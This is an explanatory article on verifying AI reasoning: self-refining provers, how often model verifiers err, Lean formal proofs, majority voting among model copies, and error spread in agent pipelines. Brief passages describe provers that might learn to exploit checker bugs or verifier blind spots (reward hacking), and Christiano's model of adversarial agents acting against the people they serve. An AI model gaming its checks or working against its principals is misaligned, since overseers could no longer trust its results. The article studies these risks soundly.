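Shao and colleagues tested refinement on 31 harder problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The model wrote a proof and an assessment of it, then used both to try to fix the faults. It repeated this until it gave itself full marks or reached the attempt limit, which ranged from one to eight. Raising the limit substantially increased the average score of the final proofs. Among 32 separate runs on each problem, the proofs the model rated highest also scored well above average, so it could tell its better proofs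 from its worse ones, at least according to the verifier.

For the contests, the researchers used a much larger search. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. In every round, it kept the 64 proofs with the best average scores and selected eight analyses of each, preferably ones that had found faults. The model then wrote a new proof from each pairing of a proof with one of its analyses, producing up to 512 new proofs per round. The search stopped after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs.

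| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, a US undergraduate contest, the model scored 118 of 120 points, above the best human score of 90. All three results come from the full search, so they can't separate the effect of repair from that of the large number of attempts.

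### Does trained checking count as self-correction?

DeepSeekMath-V2 revises its proofs without outside information, so its revisions count as intrinsic self-correction. Its training did use outside information, because mathematicians scored proofs and analyses for it. SCoRe's training also depended on outside labels. In both cases, the model applies what it learned to problems that nobody has labeled. This is compatible with the 2023 finding that models could not correct their reasoning when simply prompted to review it, because those models had no such training.

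It is less clear whether the checking improves the proofs. The verifier that measured the gains from refinement is closely related to the prover, which started each round of training as a copy of the verifier, so the two probably miss many of the same faults. The runs with more attempts also used more computation. By Kamoi and colleagues' standards, a fair test would compare them with runs that used the same amount of computation to generate new proofs. Mathematicians graded the contest proofs independently of the verifier, and their grades show that the combination of searching, checking and revising works on problems of this kind.

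### How often model verifiers are wrong

A verifier can accept invalid proofs as well as reject valid ones. In the older benchmark ProcessBench, models had to find the first wrong step in a solution. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, argue that the first error in a proof is often harmless and that the fatal one comes later. They had experts analyze 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems from beginning to end, then asked models to judge the same proofs. The last column of the table counts only the rejections whose explanation matched the experts' analysis.

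| Verifier | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but about a quarter of those rejections were based on a wrong or incomplete explanation. DeepSeek's worry about invented faults therefore applies to other models too. Models that wrote proofs well also didn't always judge them well. Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover on the undergraduate problems but accepted more invalid proofs than any other model in the table.

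These rates are probably worse than a user would see on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected plausible proofs on which a verifier had given inconsistent verdicts. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found better results on ordinary olympiad proofs in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* The six models' average accuracy across valid and invalid proofs ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27.3%, mainly because the model rejected more valid proofs.

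Naik and colleagues also describe how verifiers miss errors. Sometimes the model repeats the faulty reasoning and agrees with it. In other cases it notices a gap, fills it with its own argument, and then accepts the proof as if the argument had been there all along. One of their prompts made use of this habit by telling the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was not trivial. Across 12 different prompts, the open model GPT-OSS-120B found 137 of 140 errors at least once, but it did not find all 137 with any single prompt. With the strictest prompt alone, it found 108. With some of these prompts used separately, the model also rejected as many as 37% of correct proofs.

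Other kinds of verifiers differ in whether they are more likely to accept wrong answers or reject right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of many studies, reports that one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to MATH problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A specialized scoring model in the same survey accepted 2.0% of artificially corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

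### The verifier in TCS-Bench

Benchmarks for research-level proofs now depend on model verifiers, since experts can't grade thousands of attempts. *TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) tests models on proving 300 theorems from leading conferences in theoretical computer science. An inexpensive model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, judges each proof in four separate calls, and the proof passes if the model accepts it in at least three. The verifier also has the advantage of seeing the published proof, which doesn't exist for an open problem.

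The verifier was right more than 90% of the time on 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs labeled by experts. Paparas and colleagues call these proofs held out, but their description of the method suggests that they used the same 100 proofs to optimize the verifier's prompt. If so, the verifier is probably less accurate on new proofs.

Even with a verifier that is 90% accurate, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong depends on the prover. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong proofs and rejects 10% of correct ones, about 4% of the accepted proofs would be wrong for GPT-5.6 Pro, which scored 68%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 30%, about a quarter would be wrong, because far more of the proofs it submitted would be wrong.

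Expert audits fit this pattern, though they are small. In *LemmaBench* (2026), a model judge accepted only 7–12% of the proofs written for 240 research-level lemmas, and mathematicians confirmed 67–83% of the accepted proofs they reviewed. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a proof passed if two of three GPT-5.5 calls accepted it, and all ten accepted proofs in the audit were correct. With a sample of ten, up to about 26% of accepted proofs could still be wrong, at the 95% confidence level.

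Paparas and colleagues also found evidence that a second model judges a proof better than the model that wrote it. They ran the same search system on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which solved 54% and 55% of the problems. Then one model wrote eight critiques of the other's proof, and the system switched to the critic's own proof if at most half of the critiques were favorable. This raised the score to 71.0%, close to the 72.3% that a perfect choice between the two proofs would have achieved. By contrast, when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time. Those verdicts weren't necessarily wrong, but asking again rarely produced a different one. However, another Gemini model graded the final proofs and may share some of the critics' errors.

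Breaking a proof into steps can also help detect errors. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that an agent that checked each deduction found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs in a small test, but accepted only 8 of the 11 valid ones. In one case, it objected that a matrix might have zeros on its diagonal, which the stated condition allowed but the human expert had tacitly ruled out.

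### Why more attempts also find more of the verifier's mistakes

If a prover makes many attempts and a verifier selects one, the verifier's mistakes become more likely to decide the result. On Kong and colleagues' proofs, GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of valid proofs and 26.7% of invalid ones. At those rates, if half of a prover's attempts at a problem are valid, about 75% of the accepted ones will be valid. If only 5% are valid, that share drops to about 13%.

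If the prover cannot solve a problem, every proof the verifier accepts is wrong. The verifier has a 27% chance of accepting a single attempt, but about a 96% chance of accepting at least one of ten independent attempts. Developers use large searches mainly for problems that single attempts don't solve, which is when they most need the verifier to be right.

Checking each proof many times filters out only proofs with faults that the verifier sometimes detects. Suppose a single reading detects an ordinary fault half of the time, but one proof in 1,000 contains a fault that the verifier never detects. Requiring 64 favorable readings would eliminate almost all proofs with ordinary faults. But a search as large as DeepSeek's could produce more than 8,000 proofs of one problem, and about eight of them would have an undetectable fault and pass every reading. Refinement adds to the risk because a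 revision can reword a fault so that the verifier no longer detects it, without repairing it.

Cobbe and colleagues found in 2021 that accuracy improved as their verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then began to fall. A prover that trains against a verifier over millions of attempts may also find wrong answers that the verifier accepts. *Checking the Checkers* reports that irrelevant additions to a wrong answer can make some model judges accept it most of the time, so training could reward such additions instead of better reasoning.

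DeepSeek's contest results suggest that its verifier remained reliable. The solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 readings, and on the others the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. But it fell short of a complete solution on only four of the 24 problems, so this is a small test of whether it would accept a wrong proof after a long search.

### Checking every step with a program

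Formal proof checkers avoid most of these difficulties. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the checker most popular among mathematicians, users write definitions, statements and proofs as code. A small part of the program, the kernel, tests whether each step follows by fixed rules. The kernel does not assess whether an argument is plausible, so a confident tone or a familiar-looking formula does not affect the result.

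A language model can use Lean while it writes a proof. In Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues' *Ax-Prover* (2026), the model first writes a plan in ordinary language and turns each step into a formal statement with a placeholder for the missing proof. It then replaces the placeholders one at a time. After each replacement, Lean reports any errors and their locations, and the model tries again until the step passes. Lean therefore detects the errors and does much of the work of locating them, while the model only has to repair them. A separate call compiles the finished file, because the prover sometimes stops while errors remain. The system helped a cryptographer formalize a result about matrices and exposed a subtle gap in the informal argument.

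Lean also rejects sound arguments written in a form it can't process. The model then has to try again, but these rejections don't let errors through, so a proof can become very long without becoming less reliable. If a less reliable checker left each of 17 million lines with an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an undetected error, the whole proof would have about one chance in 24 million of being free of errors.

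A proof of that length appeared on November 20, 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The next day, the communities around Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the result. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. One of the checkers checked the whole proof in less than half an hour.

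A proof's length affects the computing resources needed to check it more than the reliability of the check. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's AI wrote in 11 days runs to 13 million lines. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, reports that an attempt to compile the proof ran out of memory, and that it compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

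### Errors in the checker itself

The remaining risk is a fault in the checker, which would affect short and long proofs alike. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that an independent checker called nanoda also accepted it, because of a different bug that its developers had already fixed in a newer version. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues had a fix for the kernel within an hour of the bug report.

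In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) concludes that independent checkers offer little protection, and writes that he knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had let through. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two separate bugs in two programs, and that users should keep both up to date. Paulson is right that the second checker failed in this case. Still, a false proof that has to exploit unrelated bugs in several current programs is much harder to produce than one that needs a single bug.

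Models have become good at finding such bugs, so a prover under pressure to succeed might learn to exploit one, as it might exploit a model verifier's mistakes. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not seen an AI agent do this unless someone asked it to. To address the risk, he had Claude write a checker, con-leche, and prove under his supervision that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still have bugs, so Breitner also produced a version in another programming language. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

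### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Lean verifies that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but it can't verify that this statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. The Xena post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and can't be proved, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

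A formal statement that differs from the intended one is more dangerous when it is true and easier to prove, because the proof will pass the checker. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. By the Xena post's count, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its headline theorem in Lean is only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume that its main result had been checked.

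For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk was small. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had given a formal statement more than a year before the proof, and experts had examined the version in Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Other theorems require people to read far more, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose formal proof, also from 2026, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The Xena post reports that its writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups.

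Even when the formal statement is correct, the written proof that accompanies it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the two don't correspond. An AI that translates a faulty written argument into Lean may replace it with a different one that works. The formal theorem is then true, but the error in the written argument remains. Checking the formal statement is enough for someone who only needs the theorem, but using Lean to find errors in a model's written reasoning also requires a faithful translation of each step.

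## Voting among copies of a model at every step

Most tasks have no checker like Lean, but a system can still give the same step to several copies of a model and compare their answers. If the copies make mistakes at random, they will rarely make the same one, and the most common answer is likely to be right.

### Reliability amplification

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed a version of this idea, called reliability amplification, in October 2016. He intended it as one part of a training method now known as iterated amplification, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes in detail. In this method, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of a weak AI agent, and combines the replies into an answer. The group should do better than a single copy, so developers train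 the agent to imitate the group's answers, form a new group from the improved agent, and repeat. If this works, a single agent eventually approximates a very large team. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small problems, such as finding distances in a network of 64 points, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. The agent learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on the right answers. Their training loop did not include voting, so the experiments did not test reliability amplification.

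Without error correction, an agent becomes more likely to fail as it combines more model calls. Suppose each call fails 1% of the time, and an agent makes ten calls that must all succeed. That agent fails about 10% of the time. An agent built from ten such agents fails 63% of the time, and one built from ten of those almost always fails.

Christiano used "failure" to mean an agent occasionally acting against the people it works for, which is worse than an arithmetic error. In his model, an agent is an adversary with probability e and well-meaning otherwise. He proposes drawing three agents, letting them talk for a while, and having each one propose an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

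The vote fails if two of the three agents are adversaries, which happens with a probability of about 3e², or 0.03% when e is 1%. With the same e, exactly one agent is an adversary in about 3% of cases. Choosing a proposal at random would then go wrong a third of the time, which brings the failure rate back to about 1%. The vote therefore helps only if the two sound agents recognize each other's proposals as good more often than chance. If they always do, the failure rate falls from e to about 3e². Christiano called this the best case and expected that imperfect recognition would usually reduce failures only by a constant factor.

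Even in the best case, voting has to reduce failures by a larger factor than the recursion multiplies them. In the ten-call example, voting on every call turns a failure rate of e into about 3e², and combining ten calls raises that to about 30e². The result is lower than e only if e is below 1/30, or about 3.3%. An agent that starts at 1% drops to about 0.3% after one round and keeps improving, while one that starts at 5% rises to about 7% and keeps getting worse.

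Voting also reduces ability somewhat, because the agents spend part of their time judging proposals. Suppose a round of combining makes failures ten times as common and a round of voting makes them 100 times rarer. One round of voting then offsets the added failures from two rounds of combining, and the method as a whole works if those two rounds add more ability than the vote removes. Christiano thought it plausible, but far from certain, that some procedure would meet this condition.

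The sound agents must also be able to agree on a good answer. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one of the 100 at random. Three agents will nearly always propose three different answers. If they can't judge each other's proposals, they can't identify a bad one, and the failure rate stays at 1% however many agents vote. Long tasks are harder because an agent's first action may only make sense as part of a plan that the other agents don't know how to continue. Christiano also assumed that the agents have roughly equal abilities, since a much cleverer adversary could make a bad proposal look good.

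Christiano's last assumption, that failures are random, matters most for language models, because a question that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others too. He treated such questions as a separate problem, which he called security amplification, and hoped to solve it by breaking every question into pieces too simple to mislead an agent.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built by researchers at Cognizant, an IT services company. It used voting to take a small language model through more than a million steps without an error. The researchers tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs, the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger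 disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution in one response usually succeeded only up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves.

MAKER uses a separate model call for every move in the Towers of Hanoi. Each prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, and the program passes both to the next call. Because no prompt includes the history of earlier replies, self-conditioning cannot build up.

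For each move, the program collects replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the new position match exactly. The program discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, which Meyerson and colleagues call red flags. About one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter replies. In one long reply, the model tried to move disk 2 although disk 1 was on top of it, identified several different moves as the only legal one, and repeated itself until it hit the token limit.

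The chance that the right answer wins such a vote has a simple formula. Assume that each vote is right with probability p, that the votes are independent, and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, such as right, wrong, right, right, right for k = 3. It contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Changing every right vote to wrong and every wrong vote to right produces a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original sequence is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the reversed one, whatever its length. Since this is true of every such pair, (p / (1 − p))^k is also the odds that the right answer wins, and its probability is

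1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

The chance of completing s steps without an error is this probability raised to the power s. The table shows the results for a model that is right 99% of the time. The last column instead covers a step on which the model is right only 40% of the time.

| Lead required, k | Errors per step, p = 0.99 | Success over 1,048,575 steps | Success on one step, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
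| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0% | 40% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0% | 31% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 16% |

Raising the required lead, k, from 3 to 4 increases the chance of success from 34% to 99%, while the number of calls rises only from about 3.2 million to 4.3 million. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step. A puzzle with 30 disks has about a thousand times as many moves, but k = 6 would give a 99.9% chance of solving it.

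This efficiency depends on small steps. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at p = 0.99, only about one reply in 23,000 would get every move right. Most of the wrong replies would differ from each other, so the program would need a huge number of calls before any answer was three votes ahead.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured several models' error rates on a random sample of steps. Small models without reasoning training did about as well as more advanced ones. The open model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but the researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, the cheapest of the proprietary models, because they found OpenAI's service more reliable than the one that hosted the open models. They estimated that k = 3 would be enough for a 95% chance of success. In the full run, all 1,048,575 moves were correct. Accepting the first answer to get three votes would also have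 worked.

### What the researchers supplied

Cognizant (2025) presents MAKER as a way to scale reliability instead of model size. But the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, so the model only had to apply a short rule to a given position. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program can solve the same puzzle. They chose it to test whether a model could carry out a known procedure without errors.

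Before each vote, the published code also discards as misformatted any reply whose new position does not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. It does not check whether a move is legal, although that would be easy, so the vote still has to catch many errors. But part of the reliability came from the disk check, which the researchers wrote for this puzzle.

In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model decide how to divide the task, which is closer to Christiano's recursion. Copies of gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, and other copies voted on the proposals. The system solved the parts, sometimes splitting them again, and copies voted on how to combine the results. With enough votes, it got every product of two 5-digit numbers in the test right, and about 95% of those of two 6-digit numbers. These tasks involve far fewer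 steps than the puzzle, and multiplication has a standard division into parts that probably appears many times in the model's training data.

### When the wrong answer is more common

The last column of the table covers a step where the model is usually wrong. A single call succeeds 40% of the time, a vote with k = 3 succeeds 23% of the time, and a vote with k = 10 less than 2%. If a task includes one such step, the chance of completing the task is no higher than the chance of getting that step right, even if the model makes no other errors.

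A right answer with 40% of the votes can still win if the wrong votes are divided among several answers. The vote fails systematically only at steps where some wrong answer is more common than the right one. A task of 1,048,575 steps has a 95% chance of containing no such steps only if they occur at a rate of about one in 20 million or less.

Before attempting the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 sampled steps to look for steps it consistently gets wrong. The model got no step wrong both times, so most of its errors were random. But the sample was too small to rule out rare steps of this kind. If the model always failed on one step in 10,000, the full puzzle would contain about 100 such steps, and a random sample of 10,000 would miss all of them 37% of the time.

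Errors in the full run were somewhat correlated. If they were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. They were both wrong on many more when the researchers kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding these red-flagged replies removed many of the double errors but barely changed the overall error rate. Red flags therefore helped mainly because the replies they removed tended to be wrong on the same steps.

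Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. The smallest disk had just moved, and the right move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. In the wrong replies, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of another peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg. It then wrote the new position with disk 13 either at the bottom of that peg or at the top. Because the program compared positions as well as moves, these replies counted as two answers, which made it easier for the right one to get three votes ahead. Further samples confirmed that the right answer was the most common, but the researchers found no apparent reason why this step was so much harder than the others.

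In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle on which voting at every step fails. Checkers Jumping starts with n red checkers and n blue checkers in a single row, with an empty cell between the two colors, and the player has to make the colors trade places. As in MAKER, each call received the strategy and made one move, and an answer needed a lead of three votes, but the researchers did not use red flags. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, solved the whole puzzle in 50 runs. The last column shows results for their own method, LEAD.

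| Checkers of each color | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Voting succeeded in 96% of runs with 16 checkers of each color but in none with 15, so the length of the task can't explain these results. Voting fails when the solution passes through a position that the model usually gets wrong. GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few moves with 15 checkers it was wrong more than half the time. Its typical mistake was to add a checker to a long row of identical ones when writing out the new position, while OpenAI's o4-mini tended to leave one out. Dai and Fan also found that models lose their place when counting identical symbols. The disks in the Towers of Hanoi have different numbers,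 which may be why voting works so well there. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, but they did not test this.

### How often copies and models make the same errors

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured shared errors on a larger scale. They had 28 models approve or reject 1,557 items, such as factual claims, solutions to math problems and short programs. Each model judged every item four times, three of them with some randomness. For each pair of judges, they estimated a correlation that is 0 if the judges' errors are independent and 1 if the errors overlap as much as the judges' error rates allow. The median correlation between repeated samples from one model was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84, so taking the majority of three samples from the same model had almost no benefit.

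Pairs of open models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. In Li and Hai's mathematical model, shared errors like these put a floor under the error rate that no number of votes can remove:

error floor = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is the accuracy of a single judge, ρ is the correlation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each judge is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, the majority vote of an unlimited number of judges is still wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for a single judge. If the errors were independent, the majority's error rate would approach zero as judges were added.

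These results look very different from MAKER's, where repeated samples rarely shared an error. The tasks may explain much of the difference. In the Towers of Hanoi, the model has a procedure to follow and occasionally slips while carrying it out. The same is true of the MD5 calculation by Pai and Xian, in which a majority vote among three copies removed most of the arithmetic errors. A typical error was to add the numbers correctly but then subtract 2^32 once instead of twice. Another copy will often avoid such a slip. But a model judging a program may lack the knowledge to recognize the fault, and asking again does not supply that knowledge.

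Extra votes can also stop improving accuracy even as the model finds right answers to more problems. In *From Discovery to Decision*, Li and Li (2026) reanalyzed published samples from Llama-3-70B on MATH problems. With 16 samples per problem, at least one was right on 80.0% of the problems, and with 1,024 samples, at least one was right on 95.2%. But the most common answer was right on only about 60% of the problems in both cases.

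### Different models in one vote

Using different models should make shared errors less likely, and Meyerson and colleagues recommend it for future systems, but the gains so far have been modest. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* tested whether GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama could determine how prediction market questions had turned out.

In this 2026 study, each model was right about 82% of the time, so a majority vote among three would be right about 91% of the time if their errors were independent. The actual gain over single models was about one percentage point. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69.

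In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of these shared errors were due to flawed questions, such as a few that asked about a document missing from the prompt and one with a contradictory answer option.

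Manrique and colleagues' figures show that majority voting helps a typical model, although they conclude that it does not help. The majority beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average of 74.6%. It lost to the best model partly because the weaker ones, with accuracies as low as 57.7%, had equal votes. A user who knows which model is best would do better to use that one. The researchers also stress that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, as a sign of how much knowledge was lost in the vote, but 15 models guessing at random among the four options would reach 98.7%.

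Choosing models from different developers does not ensure that their errors differ. In the Colombian test, models of similar ability gave similar answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and Hai also found no clear link between belonging to the same family and sharing errors, after adjusting for ability and task. Measuring which errors the models share on the given task is safer. Pushkin and Abbé did this for Checkers Jumping and found that different models had trouble with largely different moves, so a vote among different models might work well there, though they did not try one.

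### Changing the input and discarding suspect answers

A single model's errors can also be made more varied, which makes voting more accurate. In an example from Li and Li, a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no valid answer 10% of the time. If the remaining 60% all goes to one wrong answer, a vote among 16 calls picks the right answer only 7.4% of the time. If it is divided equally among 32 wrong answers, the vote picks the right one 88.7% of the time, even though each call is no more accurate. MAKER benefited in the same way at step 10,241, where its errors were split between two wrong positions.

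Li and Li tested this on a word-sorting task by shuffling the input words before each call. For Qwen3.5-4B, the accuracy of the vote rose by 21.1 percentage points, while the accuracy of single calls hardly changed. Presumably the model still made errors, but different word orders led to different ones. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes for the same reason.

Discarding suspect answers helped further. On 384 new word lists, Li and Li removed every answer that did not contain exactly the words on the list, and the accuracy of the vote rose from 74.2% to 92.2%. This filter resembles MAKER's check that no disk is missing. It never removes a right answer, but it works only where right answers have a property that a program can test. MAKER's length limit is a weaker signal, because some long replies are right. Pushkin and Abbé also doubt that red flags would catch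 an error the model makes confidently in a short, well-formed reply.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes examining the agents' reasoning instead of counting their answers, so that a well-supported answer can be chosen even if most agents disagree with it. However, model verifiers also make many errors when they judge reasoning.

### Smaller steps and longer views

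Splitting a task into smaller steps is the remedy closest to Christiano's idea of breaking up questions that mislead an agent. It clearly helps when a model makes mistakes because it has too much to do at once. But in Checkers Jumping, each call already handled a single move, and some moves were still too hard. Pushkin and Abbé found that GPT-5.2 did better on these moves when it also had to make the moves just before them. On its hardest move with 15 checkers of each color, it was right half the time when the call began with that move, 74% of the time when it began one move earlier, and every time when it began two moves earlier.

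For each move, LEAD first collects several independent answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it. The program discards any continuation that contradicts the moves already made and takes a vote on the current move from the rest. With 15 checkers of each color, LEAD used about 5.6 times as many tokens as ordinary voting but raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 0% to 100%.

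The method still takes a longer look only when some answers disagree. With 17 checkers of each color, all 17 answers often agreed on a wrong move, so the researchers had to draw 70 answers per move. The best step size depends on the task and the model. A step must be short enough for the model to complete reliably, but a model shown only one move may lack context that would help it get that move right.

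### Voting to approve an answer

All of these votes need copies to produce matching answers, which is impossible for most open-ended tasks. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol instead have one call write an answer and several others vote on whether to approve it. If too few approve, the system discards the answer and generates a new one. The copies only have to recognize a good answer, so the 99 good answers in Christiano's example are no longer an obstacle.

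In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem and then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer. Its final answer was wrong 62% of the time without the vote and 15.6% of the time with six checkers, at 6.6 times the cost. In another test, an older model had to keep a password secret from a customer who tried to trick it, and the vote lowered its failure rate from 22% to 3.2%. Watts and Sokol report that an answer needed four approvals out of six, but their predicted failure rates match their formula only if it needed three.

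Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can be made as low as desired if at least one good answer is more likely to win approval than any bad one. This condition is weaker than requiring the right answer to be the most common, but it does not hold if the checkers consistently favor a bad answer. They estimate that the system could reach one failure in a trillion at 109 to 160 times the cost of a single answer. That estimate rests on 100 sampled responses in the first test and 50 in the second, far too few to reveal a rare bad answer that most checkers would approve.

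## Checks inside pipelines and recursive calls

Voting needs several answers to the same question. In many systems, each call has a different job and works on the previous call's output, so each step produces only one answer. An error then reaches the final output unless a later call corrects or drops it, or the system checks the text between calls.

### One false figure, four agents

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, traced such errors through a chain of four model calls that wrote financial reports. The Researcher copied figures from company filings, the Analyst calculated changes and ratios, the Writer turned the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and the Reviewer checked the prose for consistency. Each agent after the first saw only the previous agent's text, so the Reviewer had no access to the filings.

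Their example starts with a false statement that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, when it was $63.1 billion. The Analyst then reported an increase of 8.3% over the previous year. The Writer wrote that costs had risen 8.3% to $71.2 billion because of supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approved this as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning". Anyone with the filing could have caught the original error by looking up one number. To check the 8.3%, they would also have to look up the previous year's costs and redo the calculation.

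Singh and Pawar call this a hallucination snowball. Unlike GPT-4, which could check its false factors if asked, the later agents here had no way to check the figure.

The researchers planted 346 false figures in the Researcher's output on 140 questions. They changed dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 percentage points (the Boeing figure, 12.8% too high, is slightly outside this range). All four agents were GPT-4o-mini. After each stage, GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the correct figures. Separately, a program compared the numbers with the source data and the Researcher's original text. Neither check changed the text. The table shows the share of planted errors that each detected.

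| Text checked | GPT-4o | Program | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
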